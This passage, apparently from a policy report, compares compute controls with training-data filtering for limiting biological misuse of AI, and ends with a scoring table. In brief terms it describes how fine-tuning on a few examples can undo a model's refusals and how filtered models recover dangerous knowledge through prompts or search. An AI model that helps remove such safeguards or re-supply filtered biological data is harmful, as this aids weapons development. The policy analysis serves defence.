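Filtering training data is the one measure here that affects the modification of open models, which chip controls barely limit. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. The cluster of 760 chips described above could do this in under a minute, so compute was never the obstacle. Filtering forces an attacker to find a large body of specialized text and the skill to use it, whereas a few examples were previously enough to undo a model's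 refusals.

Filtering training data leaves a large gap in protection. In the same study, a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. Filtering keeps that information out of the model's memory but leaves the model able to reason about what it reads, so a model that can search the internet regains much of what was filtered out, if the material is online.

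Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which may be able to work out missing facts from related ones. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, some 160 times as many as the models in the experiment. The experiment also measured biological danger through test questions, which are only a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon. Most important for policy, filtering protects only the models whose developers choose to do it. One capable open model trained on unfiltered data would give an attacker an alternative, and the earlier unfiltered models are already on people's computers.

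### Restricting the most dangerous biological data

Controlling training data is a narrower problem for models trained directly on genetic sequences, because they learn from specialized data. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Those genomes are in public databases, so anyone with the skill to fine-tune the model could try to add them.

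Some researchers therefore want to focus controls on data that is not yet public. They would keep nearly all biological data open and restrict access to a small class of results, such as those linking changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Approved scientists could still use the restricted data in a secure system.

Such data resembles a controllable chemical more than ordinary text does. It has few lawful users, and only a few well-equipped laboratories can produce it. They often do so with public money, so funders could make restrictions a condition of a grant, as the United States already does for DNA screening. But a single leak would permanently end control over the data, and experiments published before the restriction would stay available. Restrictions would also hinder vaccine researchers, who need the same results to prepare for natural outbreaks.

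### How compute and data score

The table rates each input on the features that helped earlier controls last, along with whether producers need the input again for every use.

| Feature | Compute for frontier training | Compute for running models | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacement | Mixed: better algorithms, distillation and Chinese chips | Poor: running costs fall quickly | Poor: other copies and sources |
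| Number of suppliers | Good: few chipmakers | Mixed: few chipmakers, many data centres | Poor, except for new laboratory results |
| Lawful use | Fairly good: few buyers need so many chips | Poor: harmful use looks like ordinary use | Poor, except for narrow restricted sets |
| Countries taking part | Mixed: American rules reach abroad, China builds its own supply | Mixed, for the same reason | Poor |
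| Producers affected | Good: the leading developers | Mixed: only large operations | Mixed: only developers who filter |
| Time to extend the rule | Good: days, if the government is willing | Good | Poor for anything already public |
| Repeat need | Poor: once per model | Good | Poor: once per model |

Compute for frontier training rates highest of the three, and higher than most of the drug precursors. Its weak point is repeat need, because limiting how many developers can train frontier models makes a release of weights less likely but cannot undo one.

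Controls on compute for running models have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They would keep working after a model's release, but officials would have to pick out harmful use among an enormous amount of ordinary use. Officials would also have less time to do this each year, because the cost of a given task is falling. At Roodman's rate, a task that takes $1 million of computing today, enough for a data centre to notice the customer, would cost about $6,000 in two years.
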